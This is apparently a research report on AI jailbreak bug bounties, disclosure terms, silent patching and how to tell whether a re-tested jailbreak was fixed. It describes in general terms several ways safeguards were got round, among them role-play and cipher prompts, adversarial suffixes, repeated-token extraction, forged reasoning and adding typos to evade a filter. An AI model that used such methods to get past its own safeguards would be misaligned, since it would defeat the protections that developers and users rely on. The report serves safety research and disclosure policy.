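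OpenAI requires a universal jailbreak to be a single prompt, while Anthropic accepts a prompting strategy that the tester adapts a little from question to question. OpenAI's other conditions have changed over time. In its *Bio bug bounty* (2025), the prompt had to get the model to answer ten questions from a clean chat. A month later, *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added that the prompt must not set off moderation. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept that condition but cut the number of questions to five. A jailbreak could easily be universal at one company and not at the other, and "no universal jailbreak" at OpenAI in 2025 wouldn't mean quite the same thing as in 2026.

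### How usage terms reach research

Most people who test a chatbot do so outside a bounty program, using an ordinary account and bound by the terms of service they agreed to when they opened it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most of the sensitive flaws. The prohibition is usually indirect. A company bans the production of malware or hateful text, for example, and a researcher has to try to produce it to test the safeguards. The company can then close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue.

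The best-known example is Midjourney, which sells an image generator. In January 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen reported in IEEE Spectrum that the program produced near-copies of frames from well-known films, sometimes without the user naming the film. Midjourney banned Southen after the first results appeared, and again after Southen opened a new account to continue testing. Longpre and colleagues, who include Southen, cite the case as a suspension without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. Midjourney also added a line to its terms threatening legal action or a permanent ban against people who used the service to try to violate copyright. Read literally, the line covers anyone who checks whether the program reproduces copyrighted work.

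OpenAI sent its best-known warnings in September 2024, when it released o1, its first reasoning model. ChatGPT showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the original. Ars Technica reported that people who tried to extract the hidden text received emails that accused them of trying to circumvent safeguards and threatened to cut off their access to the model. Some users were warned just for asking about the "reasoning trace". Marco Figueroa, who ran AI bug bounties at Mozilla, received a warning and complained that it got in the way of useful safety testing.

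When OpenAI released the model, it explained why it hid the model's reasoning. It wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, which meant leaving it untrained, and it didn't want to show users untrained text. It also cited competitive advantage, since a rival could train its own model on the reasoning. These are real reasons, but only monitoring concerns safety, and a researcher who got the warning couldn't tell which reason was behind it.

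OpenAI has partly changed its approach since 2024. Its public bounty of March 2026 covers model outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning. Testers can now submit such outputs for a possible reward, although OpenAI warned people in 2024 for doing roughly the same thing.

Companies also enforce their terms against each other. In August 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models, including on safety, and replied that such comparisons were standard in the industry. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had broken terms that forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. It also said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so it recognised a difference between testing a model and copying it. A graduate student whose account is banned automatically is unlikely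 to get a similar assurance about access for safety testing.

Developers do have trouble telling researchers from attackers. Someone who sends Claude hundreds of variations on a question about nerve agents could be either, and the logs look much the same. To deal with this, Anthropic vets some users by hand, checking their organisation, their record of following its policies and their information security, and then lets them use models without the classifiers. This works for an established laboratory but can't easily work for someone like Southen, whose findings the company would rather not have had. Testers with this access can learn a lot about the model, but they can't find out whether the classifiers can be beaten.

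### The safe-harbour proposal and what became of it

Security researchers have faced the same problem for decades. Their usual answer is a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Longpre and colleagues proposed extending safe harbours to AI research, including work on harmful answers that isn't security research in the usual sense.

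The paper asks companies to promise not to sue researchers who follow their disclosure policies (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend those researchers' accounts (a technical safe harbour). Since companies can hardly exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher, it suggests that they let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who gets a protected account. If they don't, it asks them to at least offer a transparent appeal to people who lose their accounts while doing research.

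The paper's evidence of the harm comes largely from informal conversations among its authors and their colleagues, so it can't show how much research was prevented. But it is plausible that, as the paper reports, researchers chose milder subjects to stay out of trouble, shared findings only with close contacts, and believed that it helped to know somebody at the company. Losing an account is also a serious setback for people whose other projects depend on the same model.

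In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to research and disclose vulnerabilities under its rules. The promise doesn't mention account bans. Anthropic also decides in its "sole determination" who acted in good faith, and Longpre and colleagues had objected to this kind of discretion. In the same policy, Anthropic lists adversarial testing of its models as out of scope, then immediately invites people to report jailbreaks by email, so someone who accepts the invitation can't be sure that the promise applies.

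The May 2026 version has nearly the same wording. HackerOne's record of that policy has a field for an AI safe harbour, which suggests that companies can now attach one to their programmes. Anthropic's field is empty, but its field for HackerOne's general safe harbour is empty too, so the reason may be administrative.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most capable models, commits companies to using independent outside evaluators before release, unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. After release, companies have to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards.

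Companies that sign also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators avoid certain kinds of harm and follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases such as a finding that would be dangerous to release. These terms are very close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for, though they would have had trouble getting a company to agree to the deadline. But the terms protect evaluators whom the company has accepted. They probably wouldn't help someone testing on a $20 subscription, or a bounty hunter who has signed a separate agreement.

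### What reaches the public

Bounties produce findings that might otherwise have stayed private or gone to someone who would misuse them. They are also cheap. Anthropic paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours of work in the 2025 demo, or roughly $15 an hour. All four successful runs came after Anthropic announced the prizes, although the participants had also had more time by then. Paid contests can also lead to open research, as OpenAI's gpt-oss contest led to Ye and Cui's work on forged reasoning.

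Publication was easier there because the target was an open model. The terms for closed models are stricter. In its security policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until the company has confirmed in writing. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation. The non-disclosure agreement for the OpenAI biology rounds covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

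There is a strong case for keeping a working biology jailbreak secret, because the prompt could help someone make a weapon and OpenAI can use the finding just as well if it stays private. The case for keeping everything else secret is much weaker, since the number of testers, the hours they spent and whether anyone succeeded don't help an attacker much. Anthropic published all of this in 2025, along with the winners' names and the general kinds of trick they used, such as ciphers and role-play. This is better evidence than most outside reports of a jailbreak, because Anthropic was confirming against its own interest that its safeguards had failed once.

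OpenAI did not say in its July 2026 announcement whether anyone had won an earlier round. The company had just doubled the reward after cutting the questions from ten to five. Perhaps nobody had won and it wanted to attract better testers, or perhaps somebody had and it wanted more winning entries. Knowing which would help anyone trying to judge how safe GPT-5.6 is.

Confidentiality also skews the record. Private programmes presumably admit some of the best jailbreakers, whose results the public doesn't see. Bounty programmes independent of the developers can have the same effect. One of these, 0DIN, pays for jailbreaks of many companies' models. Its *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, published shortly after the government order against Fable 5, reported that the programme had collected 11 jailbreaks of that model before the famous one became public. 0DIN has an obvious interest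 in the story, and a count can't show whether the jailbreaks were serious. If the count is even roughly right, though, the argument in June was about a small part of what testers had already found.

Claims published outside a bounty programme can be hard to settle. When a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic examined the examples and said Fable 5 hadn't produced some of them, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic could well be right that some came from elsewhere, because a tester can easily miss Fable 5's switch to another model. A bounty with a fixed list of questions and a grader would have settled this quickly, but the public had only the researcher's screenshots and the company's denial.

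Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks, from July 2026, may add a small incentive to keep flaws secret. Under the discoverability criterion, Anthropic gives a technique zero points if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and full points if it's already public. This is a sensible measure of immediate danger, since attackers can't use a technique they haven't heard of. But a company can then get a lower severity score for the same flaw by persuading the finder not to publish.

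## How the responses compare, and the argument over announcing fixes

A bounty agreement can keep a jailbreak secret even after the developer has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the rules of Anthropic's private programme, which bar testers from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. Outside such agreements, developers decide for themselves how much to say about a fix, and their choices have varied a lot:

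| Case | Did the attack come from an open model? | Place of the fix | Did the developer announce it? | Time to fix | Who checked the fix | What outsiders can still verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffixes, 2023 | Yes, Vicuna | Probably a text filter | No | Probably days | Chao and colleagues, but with their own later strings | The attack on Vicuna |
| Repeated words in ChatGPT, 2023 | No | Filter | No, but users saw a warning | About three months at most | Journalists, then Dropbox | The team's results on open models |
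| Repeated two-token strings, 2024 | No | Filter | No, Dropbox published it | Five days at most | Dropbox, with the same string before and after | Only Dropbox's dated records |
| Output scores, 2024 | Researchers tested it on open models first | Interface | Only through the researchers' paper | About three months | Customers whose code stopped working | The method on open models |
| Extracted books, 2025 | Partly, since results on Llama guided the choice of books | No known fix | No | Attack still worked on some systems after 90 days | Ahmed and colleagues | The related result on Llama |
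| Inception, 2025 | No | Unknown | No, but CERT/CC did | Unknown | Kuszmar, who reported it working on Claude in 2026 | Whether the prompts work on models still on sale |
| Forged reasoning, 2025–26 | Yes, gpt-oss | Model training | It published figures for a very similar attack | Less than a year | OpenAI | The explanation, on gpt-oss |
| Prefilled answers, 2026 | No, researchers attacked Claude directly | Interface | Yes, without quite giving safety as the reason | About two years after a 2024 paper | Any customer, since the API returns an error | The attack on open models and Claude Haiku 4.5 |
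| Fable 5, 2026 | No | Classifier | Yes, in detail | 22 days at most | Anthropic and CAISI | How often Fable 5 blocks harmless coding requests |

### Patterns in the nine cases

Both interface changes became public, but developers mostly said little about their filters. The simplest explanation is that a company can hardly hide a change that breaks customers' programs, though OpenAI's customers had to guess why the company had made its change.

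The pattern could easily be chance. On a generous count, developers acknowledged their changes in four of the eight cases with a known or suspected fix: the two interface changes, the training against forged reasoning, and Fable 5's classifier. If the type of fix had no effect on whether developers acknowledged it, both interface changes would be among those four about 21% of the time.

Filters were generally the fastest fixes in the table, but some fixes are even faster. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent sessions that worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. The attack relied partly on ordinary software flaws, which are usually easier to repair than a model's behaviour.

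OpenAI's change is the best-documented fix, with dated results from Dropbox before and after it, but it left outsiders the least to test. Nobody can repeat the test from before the change. The response to the 2023 suffixes is much less clear, but anyone can still run that attack on Vicuna.

A handful of well-known cases can't show how common silent patching is. These cases are known because a researcher published a paper, a journalist wrote an article or a customer complained, and a successful silent patch may lead to none of these. The table has fewer cases than the number of vulnerabilities the UK's AI Security Institute found in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent alone. Burges Salmon reports that the institute found over a dozen, which led to fixes in the products and the classifiers.

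Researchers can also suspect a silent patch where there wasn't one, and some companies don't fix the problem at all. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) mentions a team that reported an attack on several commercial language systems. The team got little response, and most of the providers had not fixed the problem at the time.

### The case for quiet fixes

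Announcing a fix can help attackers. Anthropic notes that people can sometimes build a software exploit from a public report or from the patch. If OpenAI had announced in 2023 that it now blocked prompts repeating a single token, many readers would have tried repeating a sequence of two tokens. An announcement can also point attackers to older versions of the model that are still sold without the fix.

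The usual reply is that attackers find out anyway, because their prompt stops working. Automated attacks like the UK institute's 2026 method don't need an announcement, since they rely only on the model's responses. This reply is good for expert attackers and weaker for casual ones, who may give up when a copied prompt fails but would try again if they knew what had changed.

A secret filter can also be narrower because users can't easily probe it, which was part of Anthropic's reason for hiding one of Fable 5's safeguards. But users can't check whether a hidden filter is narrow, and a narrow filter fails once somebody finds an attack it doesn't cover, as Dropbox did. Anthropic was also arguing for hiding individual blocks, and a developer can tell users when it blocks a request without publishing the filter's rules.

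The third argument, a practical one, is that filters change too often to list. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may change in response to feedback and experience. OpenAI may have no separate fix to announce when it trains a model against a constantly changing attacker. A developer could still record the date of each change without explaining it, much as software companies release minor updates with hardly any notes. This would add little work, though outsiders wouldn't learn much from it.

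Companies may also keep quiet to limit their legal liability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that a developer's records of a risk could help plaintiffs prove negligence, and suggest that this gives companies a reason to leave jailbreak reports unanswered. The incentive is real, but they don't show that any company stayed silent because of it.

### The case for announcing them

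Customers can't judge their exposure to a flaw they haven't heard about. A company that built a product on the model might want to search its logs for misuse or add its own filter. It would also need to know which versions were affected. *FLARE-AI* points out that Claude comes in several families, versions and modes, and that people use it through a website, an API and other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. A fix in one of these might not reach the others.

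Developers can answer that customers have nothing to install, so a notice would only worry them. Microsoft gave up this argument for critical cloud flaws in 2024. The argument is also weak for serious jailbreaks, because customers can do useful things besides installing a patch.

Other developers may have the same flaw. Inception worked on chatbots from eight companies, and a silent patch at one of them would have left the other seven vulnerable. *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when those competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

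The best reply is that companies can warn each other privately. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to do this. But three of the eight companies affected by Inception (DeepSeek, Mistral and X) are not members, so a warning inside the forum might not have reached them.

Researchers can't easily tell whether an attack failed because of a fix or by chance. If an attack works on 20% of independent tries, it will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time without any change to the model. More attempts would show whether the success rate had fallen, but not whether the developer had fixed the reported flaw or changed something else. Repeated attempts could also get the researcher's account banned.

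Most of the good arguments for secrecy are about details and timing. Once a fix covers every version still on sale, a developer could publish the date of the fix, the affected products and the general kind of attack, while withholding the prompt and the filter's rules. This would give customers and other developers most of what they need and help attackers only a little. Anthropic disclosed roughly this much about Fable 5, and the model still withstood FAR.AI's tests four weeks later. But Fable 5 had unusually strong safeguards, and a weaker filter might fail after a similar disclosure.

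### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee proposed a standard process in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. The developer first publishes an extended model card describing the system's purpose (its intent) and known limitations (its scope). A flaw is any unexpected behaviour outside that intent and scope. For example, one spam email getting past a filter is an expected error, but an easy way to get any email past it is worth reporting.

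The process then has four steps:

1. Someone submits a set of inputs, the outputs the system should not have produced, and an explanation of how they violate the model card.
2. The developer checks that the examples support the report and decides whether to accept it. It can reject a report whose examples are statistically biased.
3. If the developer rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel. The developer can show the panel confidential data without publishing it.
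4. If the report is accepted, the system keeps the examples and reruns them periodically, because a later version of the model may bring the flaw back.

The last two steps would have helped in the cases above. The public never saw the Amazon report on Fable 5, but an independent panel could have read it. Periodic tests of the Inception prompts would have shown whether Anthropic ever blocked them and, if so, when they started working again.

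A weakness of the proposal, however, is that developers write their own model cards. The scope section is mainly meant to exclude known problems that they can't or don't intend to resolve within a year, so a company could list jailbreaks as a known limitation and reject most reports of them. The panel could still recommend publishing a harmful problem outside the stated scope if it arises in a common use of the model.

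Organisers tested the process in 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference, with the Allen Institute for AI as the developer. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes six challenges for developers, including the workload of judging reports and problems with tools and documentation. Some people helped participants discuss their reports with the institute, but the judges came from the institute and its safety partner, with support from other companies and volunteers. The trial was therefore a better test of the paperwork than of an independent panel. It also couldn't show how the process would handle a hidden patch, because the institute publishes its models' weights.

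### One report for every affected company

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that the systems for reporting AI flaws were neither streamlined nor able to work together. *FLARE-AI*, on which Longpre is also a lead author, builds on that work and takes a similarly broad view of what people should be able to report, from security holes to harm that has already happened.

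Its survey of 12 reporting systems found that only three accept anonymous reports. OpenAI's form on the bounty site Bugcrowd has seven fields, while the one from MITRE, a US research organisation, has 53. Most forms ask for little about the model beyond its name, although developers also need to know the version and how the user accessed it. Researchers who found a flaw in several companies' models often had to fill in a separate form for each company.

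The FLARE-AI tool replaces these with one form, which has six required fields and up to 30 in all. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to submit as evidence. The tool then produces a report that other software can read, and the reporter can send it simultaneously to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and databases.

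*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a related idea, in which coordination centres would pass on reports by subject. Meta could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", for instance, and a government agency to those about cybersecurity. Neither idea would make developers announce fixes. FLARE-AI also keeps no central store of reports, which protects the people who file them but means nobody can use it to count the flaws developers have fixed.

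Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent clearinghouse. It would notify every affected developer at the same time, give them a limited period to make fixes, and then help the finder publish. It would also publish aggregate figures for each model, including the number of jailbreaks, their severity and how long they took to fix. These figures would help attackers very little and would provide data on silent patches that nobody has.

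### What was in place by late 2026

Private sharing among developers has made the most progress. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that they have since exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. It gives no numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether a typical jailbreak report reaches the other members.

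The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defends this secrecy by arguing that companies share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. Members may use what they learn only for safety and security, such as improving filters or tests. The forum also wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from formal reports to governments, and thinks near-misses generally belong in the voluntary system. The secrecy could well make companies more candid with each other, but it doesn't help customers or outside researchers. The forum planned to bring in other leading AI companies.

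FLARE-AI came out in July 2026 and can send reports to CERT/CC. Several organisations had committed to receiving its reports, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave described it in August as an early-stage project that depended on developers choosing to take part.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave were more impressed by Anthropic's new channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Finders can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure after the government order, rather than a difference in risk, made Anthropic more open here than in its programme for biological and similar weapons. Anthropic also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent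 testing.

Reporting a jailbreak elsewhere could be much harder. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Of the 264 AI companies that Piao and colleagues studied in 2025, 36% had no public channel for reporting any kind of vulnerability, though the figure was only 8% among companies that provide the underlying models. Policies treated jailbreaks as in scope only 27% of the time, compared with 71% for prompt injection.

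Governments hadn't settled how much the public should learn about jailbreaks. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute welcomed bounties for finding ways around AI safeguards and advised developers to make reports easy to track and reproduce. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two agencies left open how public such programmes should be. In a June 2026 commentary, CNAS proposed that the US government decide when to authorise disclosure of a jailbreak.

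## What a failed re-test shows, and how a patched finding can be kept checkable

Developers announce few of their fixes, so outsiders mostly look for them by running a published attack again. If this re-test fails, it's tempting to conclude that the developer has patched the attack. That may well be right, but several other things could produce the same failure:

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
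|---|---|
| The developer blocked the exact string | A reworded string still works |
| The developer fixed the weakness more generally | New strings made by the same method also fail |
| The developer replaced or withdrew the model | The attack still works on the old snapshot, if anyone can reach it |
| Chance | The rate recovers when the team runs more tries |
| The second team used a stricter judge | The first judge counts more successes in the same answers |
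| The second team rebuilt the attack wrongly | The rebuilt attack also does worse on an open model where the original worked |
| The first result was too high | The original logs show extra tries, a lenient judge or a choice of the best result |

Researchers run into some of these problems even with models that nobody can patch. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested published attacks on eight open-weight models and sometimes couldn't match the published success rates. They partly blame the lack of a standard definition of success. Some studies count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal as a success, while others require the answer to fulfil the harmful request. Some of the attacks were also several years old, and newer models may resist them better.

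Rebuilding an attack from a paper can go wrong too. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents read jailbreak papers and turn the attacks into working programs. They ran 30 rebuilt attacks on the same target models as the original papers and, where feasible, with the same judges. On average, the rebuilt attacks scored within 0.3 percentage points of the published rates. Individual attacks scored between 16 points below and 20 points above the published rates, with a typical gap of about 6 points. The average makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the agents could retry an attack that scored more than 10 points too low but not one that scored too high.

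The original code made a large difference. On five attacks, the agents reached an average success rate of 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% when they could also read the code. The published average was 77.0%. For GTA, an attack on GPT-4o, the rate rose from about 51% to 100%. Someone who had rebuilt GTA from the paper and got 51% could easily have concluded that OpenAI had partly patched it. Fang and colleagues chose these five attacks partly because they had shown unusually large gains, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

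### From 34 successes to 5

Suppose a team tries a suffix on 100 forbidden requests to a closed model, and it works on 34. A year later, a second team finds that it works on 5 out of 100. An early version of the JailbreakBench paper reported a very similar drop on GPT-3.5.

Chance is easy to check. There were 39 successes in 200 tries. If the true rate had stayed the same, those 39 would have fallen randomly between the two batches, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

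P = 2 × Σ C(100, k) · C(100, 39 − k) / C(200, 39), summed over k = 0 to 5

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This comes to about 0.0000002, or one in five million. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly 25–44% and 2–11%, don't come close to overlapping either.

The calculation assumes that the 100 requests are independent. If they were ten questions, each worded in ten ways, the evidence would be much weaker. Otherwise, we can disregard chance as an explanation.

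But the model may still not have changed at all. If the first team allowed eight tries per request and the second allowed one, a suffix that always worked 5% of the time would give

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

in the first test and 5% in the second. This isn't far-fetched, because Zou and colleagues checked eight answers per prompt when they attacked PaLM 2 in 2023.

A change of judge could also produce the whole fall in the success rate. The automated judge in the MLCommons benchmark wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers when Maple and colleagues compared it with human labels. At that error rate, a judge would count about 38 successful attacks in 100 against a model that gave no harmful answers. The error rate can't have been that high across the whole benchmark, since the judge flagged only 18.65% of all answers under attack. It presumably made most of its mistakes on answers that were hard to classify,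 but jailbreaks produce many of those.

Researchers can also inflate a result by testing many strings and reporting the best one. If 20 strings each work 20% of the time, the best will typically succeed in about 28 of 100 attempts. Selecting the best string could explain part of a drop on re-test, but hardly one from 34 to 5, because a string that works 5% of the time would essentially never succeed 34 times in 100, however many others the team tried.

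So the one-in-five-million figure disposes of one explanation in the table and leaves the other six.

### Old and new strings on old and current models

The second team can narrow these down with four tests. It sends the published string, and new strings made by the same method, to both the old snapshot and the current model. As a control, it also runs the published string on the open-weight model that the first team used to develop it. Those weights haven't changed, so the string should work there as well as it used to.

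The table gives the number of successes we would expect per 100 requests, in idealised form:

| What really happened | Old string, old snapshot | New strings, old snapshot | Old string, current model | New strings, current model | Old string, open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks the exact string on every version | 5 | 34 | 5 | 34 | Unchanged |
| A safeguard blocks this kind of attack on every version | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Unchanged |
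| The current model resists the attack, and the old one is as it was | 34 | 34 | 5 | 5 | Unchanged |
| The current model resists only the old string | 34 | 34 | 5 | 34 | Unchanged |
| The second team ran the attack wrongly or used a stricter judge | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Lower |
| The first team overstated its result on the closed model | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Unchanged |

Most of the rows differ, but a general safeguard and an overstated first result give the same numbers. To tell those two apart, someone has to count the tries in the first team's saved answers and grade the answers again, which is impossible if the team kept only its success rate.

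The tests also depend on the old snapshot. Once the developer retires it, only the last three columns remain. Testers then can't distinguish a filter on the exact string from a model that has learned to resist only that string, or a general safeguard from a more resistant new model.

*All in How You Ask for It* (2024) came close to running all four tests on GPT-3.5. It compared hand-written jailbreaks with new prompts generated for each target, using model snapshots from March, June and November 2023. The success rate of the hand-written prompts fell from 77.2% to 66.1% and then 51.3%, while that of the generated prompts stayed above 80%. This is closest to the fourth row of the table, because the newer snapshots were better at resisting familiar prompts but not noticeably better at resisting new ones. However, the generated prompts came from a different method, so the two rates aren't strictly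 comparable, and there was no open-weight control.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online and tested prompts from the largest groups on the same three snapshots. The average success rate was 68.5% in March, 67.1% in June and 10.3% in November. Without a jailbreak, the model answered the same forbidden questions about 41% of the time on all three snapshots, so it hadn't become stricter in general.

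Shen and colleagues then attached the failed prompts to harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, and the November model still refused. It was evidently reacting to the jailbreak prompt rather than the question. They suspected an undisclosed safeguard, which seems right, but couldn't tell whether it was a filter or the result of training.

The safeguard was fairly easy to get around. Adding typos to 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised the top success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. The average success rate rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the rewording method. Researchers often needed seven to ten rewordings to beat the original rate, so some of the gain may have come from extra tries. Even with rewording, the average stayed far below its March level, so the safeguard covered more than the prompts' exact wording.

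These two studies also give very different rates for hand-written jailbreaks on the November snapshot, 51.3% and 10.3%. The snapshot had the same name in both, so the gap probably comes mostly from the choice of prompts, questions and judges. If one team had presented its result as a re-test of the other's, readers could have concluded that a patch had worked very well or failed badly, depending on which result came first.

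### What happens to attacks as models change

Repeated measurements show uneven improvement. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tried a popular role-play jailbreak on 100 sensitive questions and labelled the answers by hand. Between the March and June 2023 versions, GPT-4's rate of direct answers fell from 78% to 31%. GPT-3.5's fell only from 100% to 96%, and the model answered slightly more of the questions without a jailbreak than it had before.

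*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* suggests that OpenAI had probably given GPT-4 a stronger safety layer. That's plausible, but GPT-4 had also become much worse at following instructions. When asked for answers in a particular format, it complied 99.5% of the time in March 2023 and 0.5% in June. The jailbreak told the model to act as an amoral chatbot, and a model that ignored more instructions might have ignored that one too, so OpenAI may have weakened the attack by accident.

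Chen and colleagues also ran the same version twice to separate change from noise. On an opinion survey, two runs of GPT-3.5's March version disagreed on 2.8% of answers and two runs of its June version on 7.0%, while 27% of its answers changed between March and June. Anyone re-testing a jailbreak could do the same, because a difference between two versions means little if the same version varies just as much between runs.

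Resistance to jailbreaks can also fall from one model version to the next. According to *Robustness Over Time* (2023), the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than both the June version before it and the 0125 version after it. An attack could therefore have failed in November and worked again on the next version without anyone deliberately removing a patch. The same could have happened to the Inception jailbreak on Claude.

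*JailbreakRadar* (2024) reports tests repeated every two weeks. On GPT-3.5, every attack became less successful except PAIR, which writes new prompts by trying them on the target. Results on GPT-4 were steadier. Small fluctuations continued after GPT-3.5 moved to version 0125, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI was still adjusting the model. Ordinary randomness could also explain the fluctuations.

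PAIR worked on 62% of requests to GPT-4 when it was published in October 2023, and the version that Fang and colleagues rebuilt still worked on 64%. The rebuilt version of TAP, which also refines its prompts against the target, worked on 86% of requests to GPT-4o but on none to the newer GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 was still vulnerable to a different attack from the same collection, which worked 94% of the time.

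Sometimes the model changes before the first study is finished. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measured whether models would try to persuade people on harmful topics. During that work, Google changed the Gemini version behind its interface twice and phased out the earlier ones. The study tested two previews and the final release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The May preview attempted persuasion on extreme topics very often, and the June release did so far less often. A team that began work in August and tested only the June release would have had trouble confirming the May result.

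The bounty company 0DIN runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model at release. It counted 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, and concluded that each release resists more of the old techniques than the one before.

The direction is believable, but the numbers are hard to use. 0DIN gives neither the size of the catalogue nor the number of tries, so readers can't convert the counts into success rates. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before the run finished, so 0DIN treats 11 as a minimum. Testing with old jailbreaks also favours new models, whose developers have had time to train against them, and the results are weak evidence about new attacks. 0DIN sells a scanner for this kind of testing and promotes it in the same post.

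### Detecting a change that nobody announced

Statisticians have a standard way to check whether two sets of data come from the same source, and Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied it to language models. The auditor sends the same prompts to a model at two different times, or to two services that claim to offer the same model, and collects several answers to each prompt. The test then compares the answers position by position and counts how often they match:

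D = (average matches within the first set) + (average matches within the second set) − 2 × (average matches between the sets)

Suppose two answers from the same set match at 12 positions on average, while answers from different sets match at 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To check whether 6 is surprisingly large, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two random sets and recalculates D, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If ten of the shuffles give 6 or more, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 1% of the time.

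Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered, for instance by storing the weights less precisely. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected the median alteration 77.4% of the time. They then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per test, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

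Llama's weights are public, so the auditors could generate the correct answers for comparison at any time. With a closed model, auditors can compare only against answers that somebody collected before the change.

If the interface returns probabilities, a much cheaper test is possible. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for over four months and recorded the log-probabilities of the likeliest next tokens. These fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, so they averaged each token's value over a day and compared it with the next day's average:

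S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i, and n is the number of tokens. In the laboratory, this test could detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on services offering open-weight models. An open-weight model is therefore a stable control only if the researcher runs a saved copy, because a hosting company can change its own copy or the software around it. They found no changes on 19 OpenAI services, which is reassuring for researchers who rely on OpenAI's dated snapshots, although the test flagged only large shifts.

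Most interfaces don't return probabilities. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, did so. In a follow-up, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore used only the text of the answers. They looked for prompts where two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. If the scores of the two tokens differ by δ, the odds of getting the higher-scoring one are

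e^(δ/T) to 1

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Suppose a small update moves the scores apart by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the odds go from even to about 1.05 to 1, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.01, they go from even to about 148 to 1. A prompt that used to produce two different first words now almost always produces one.

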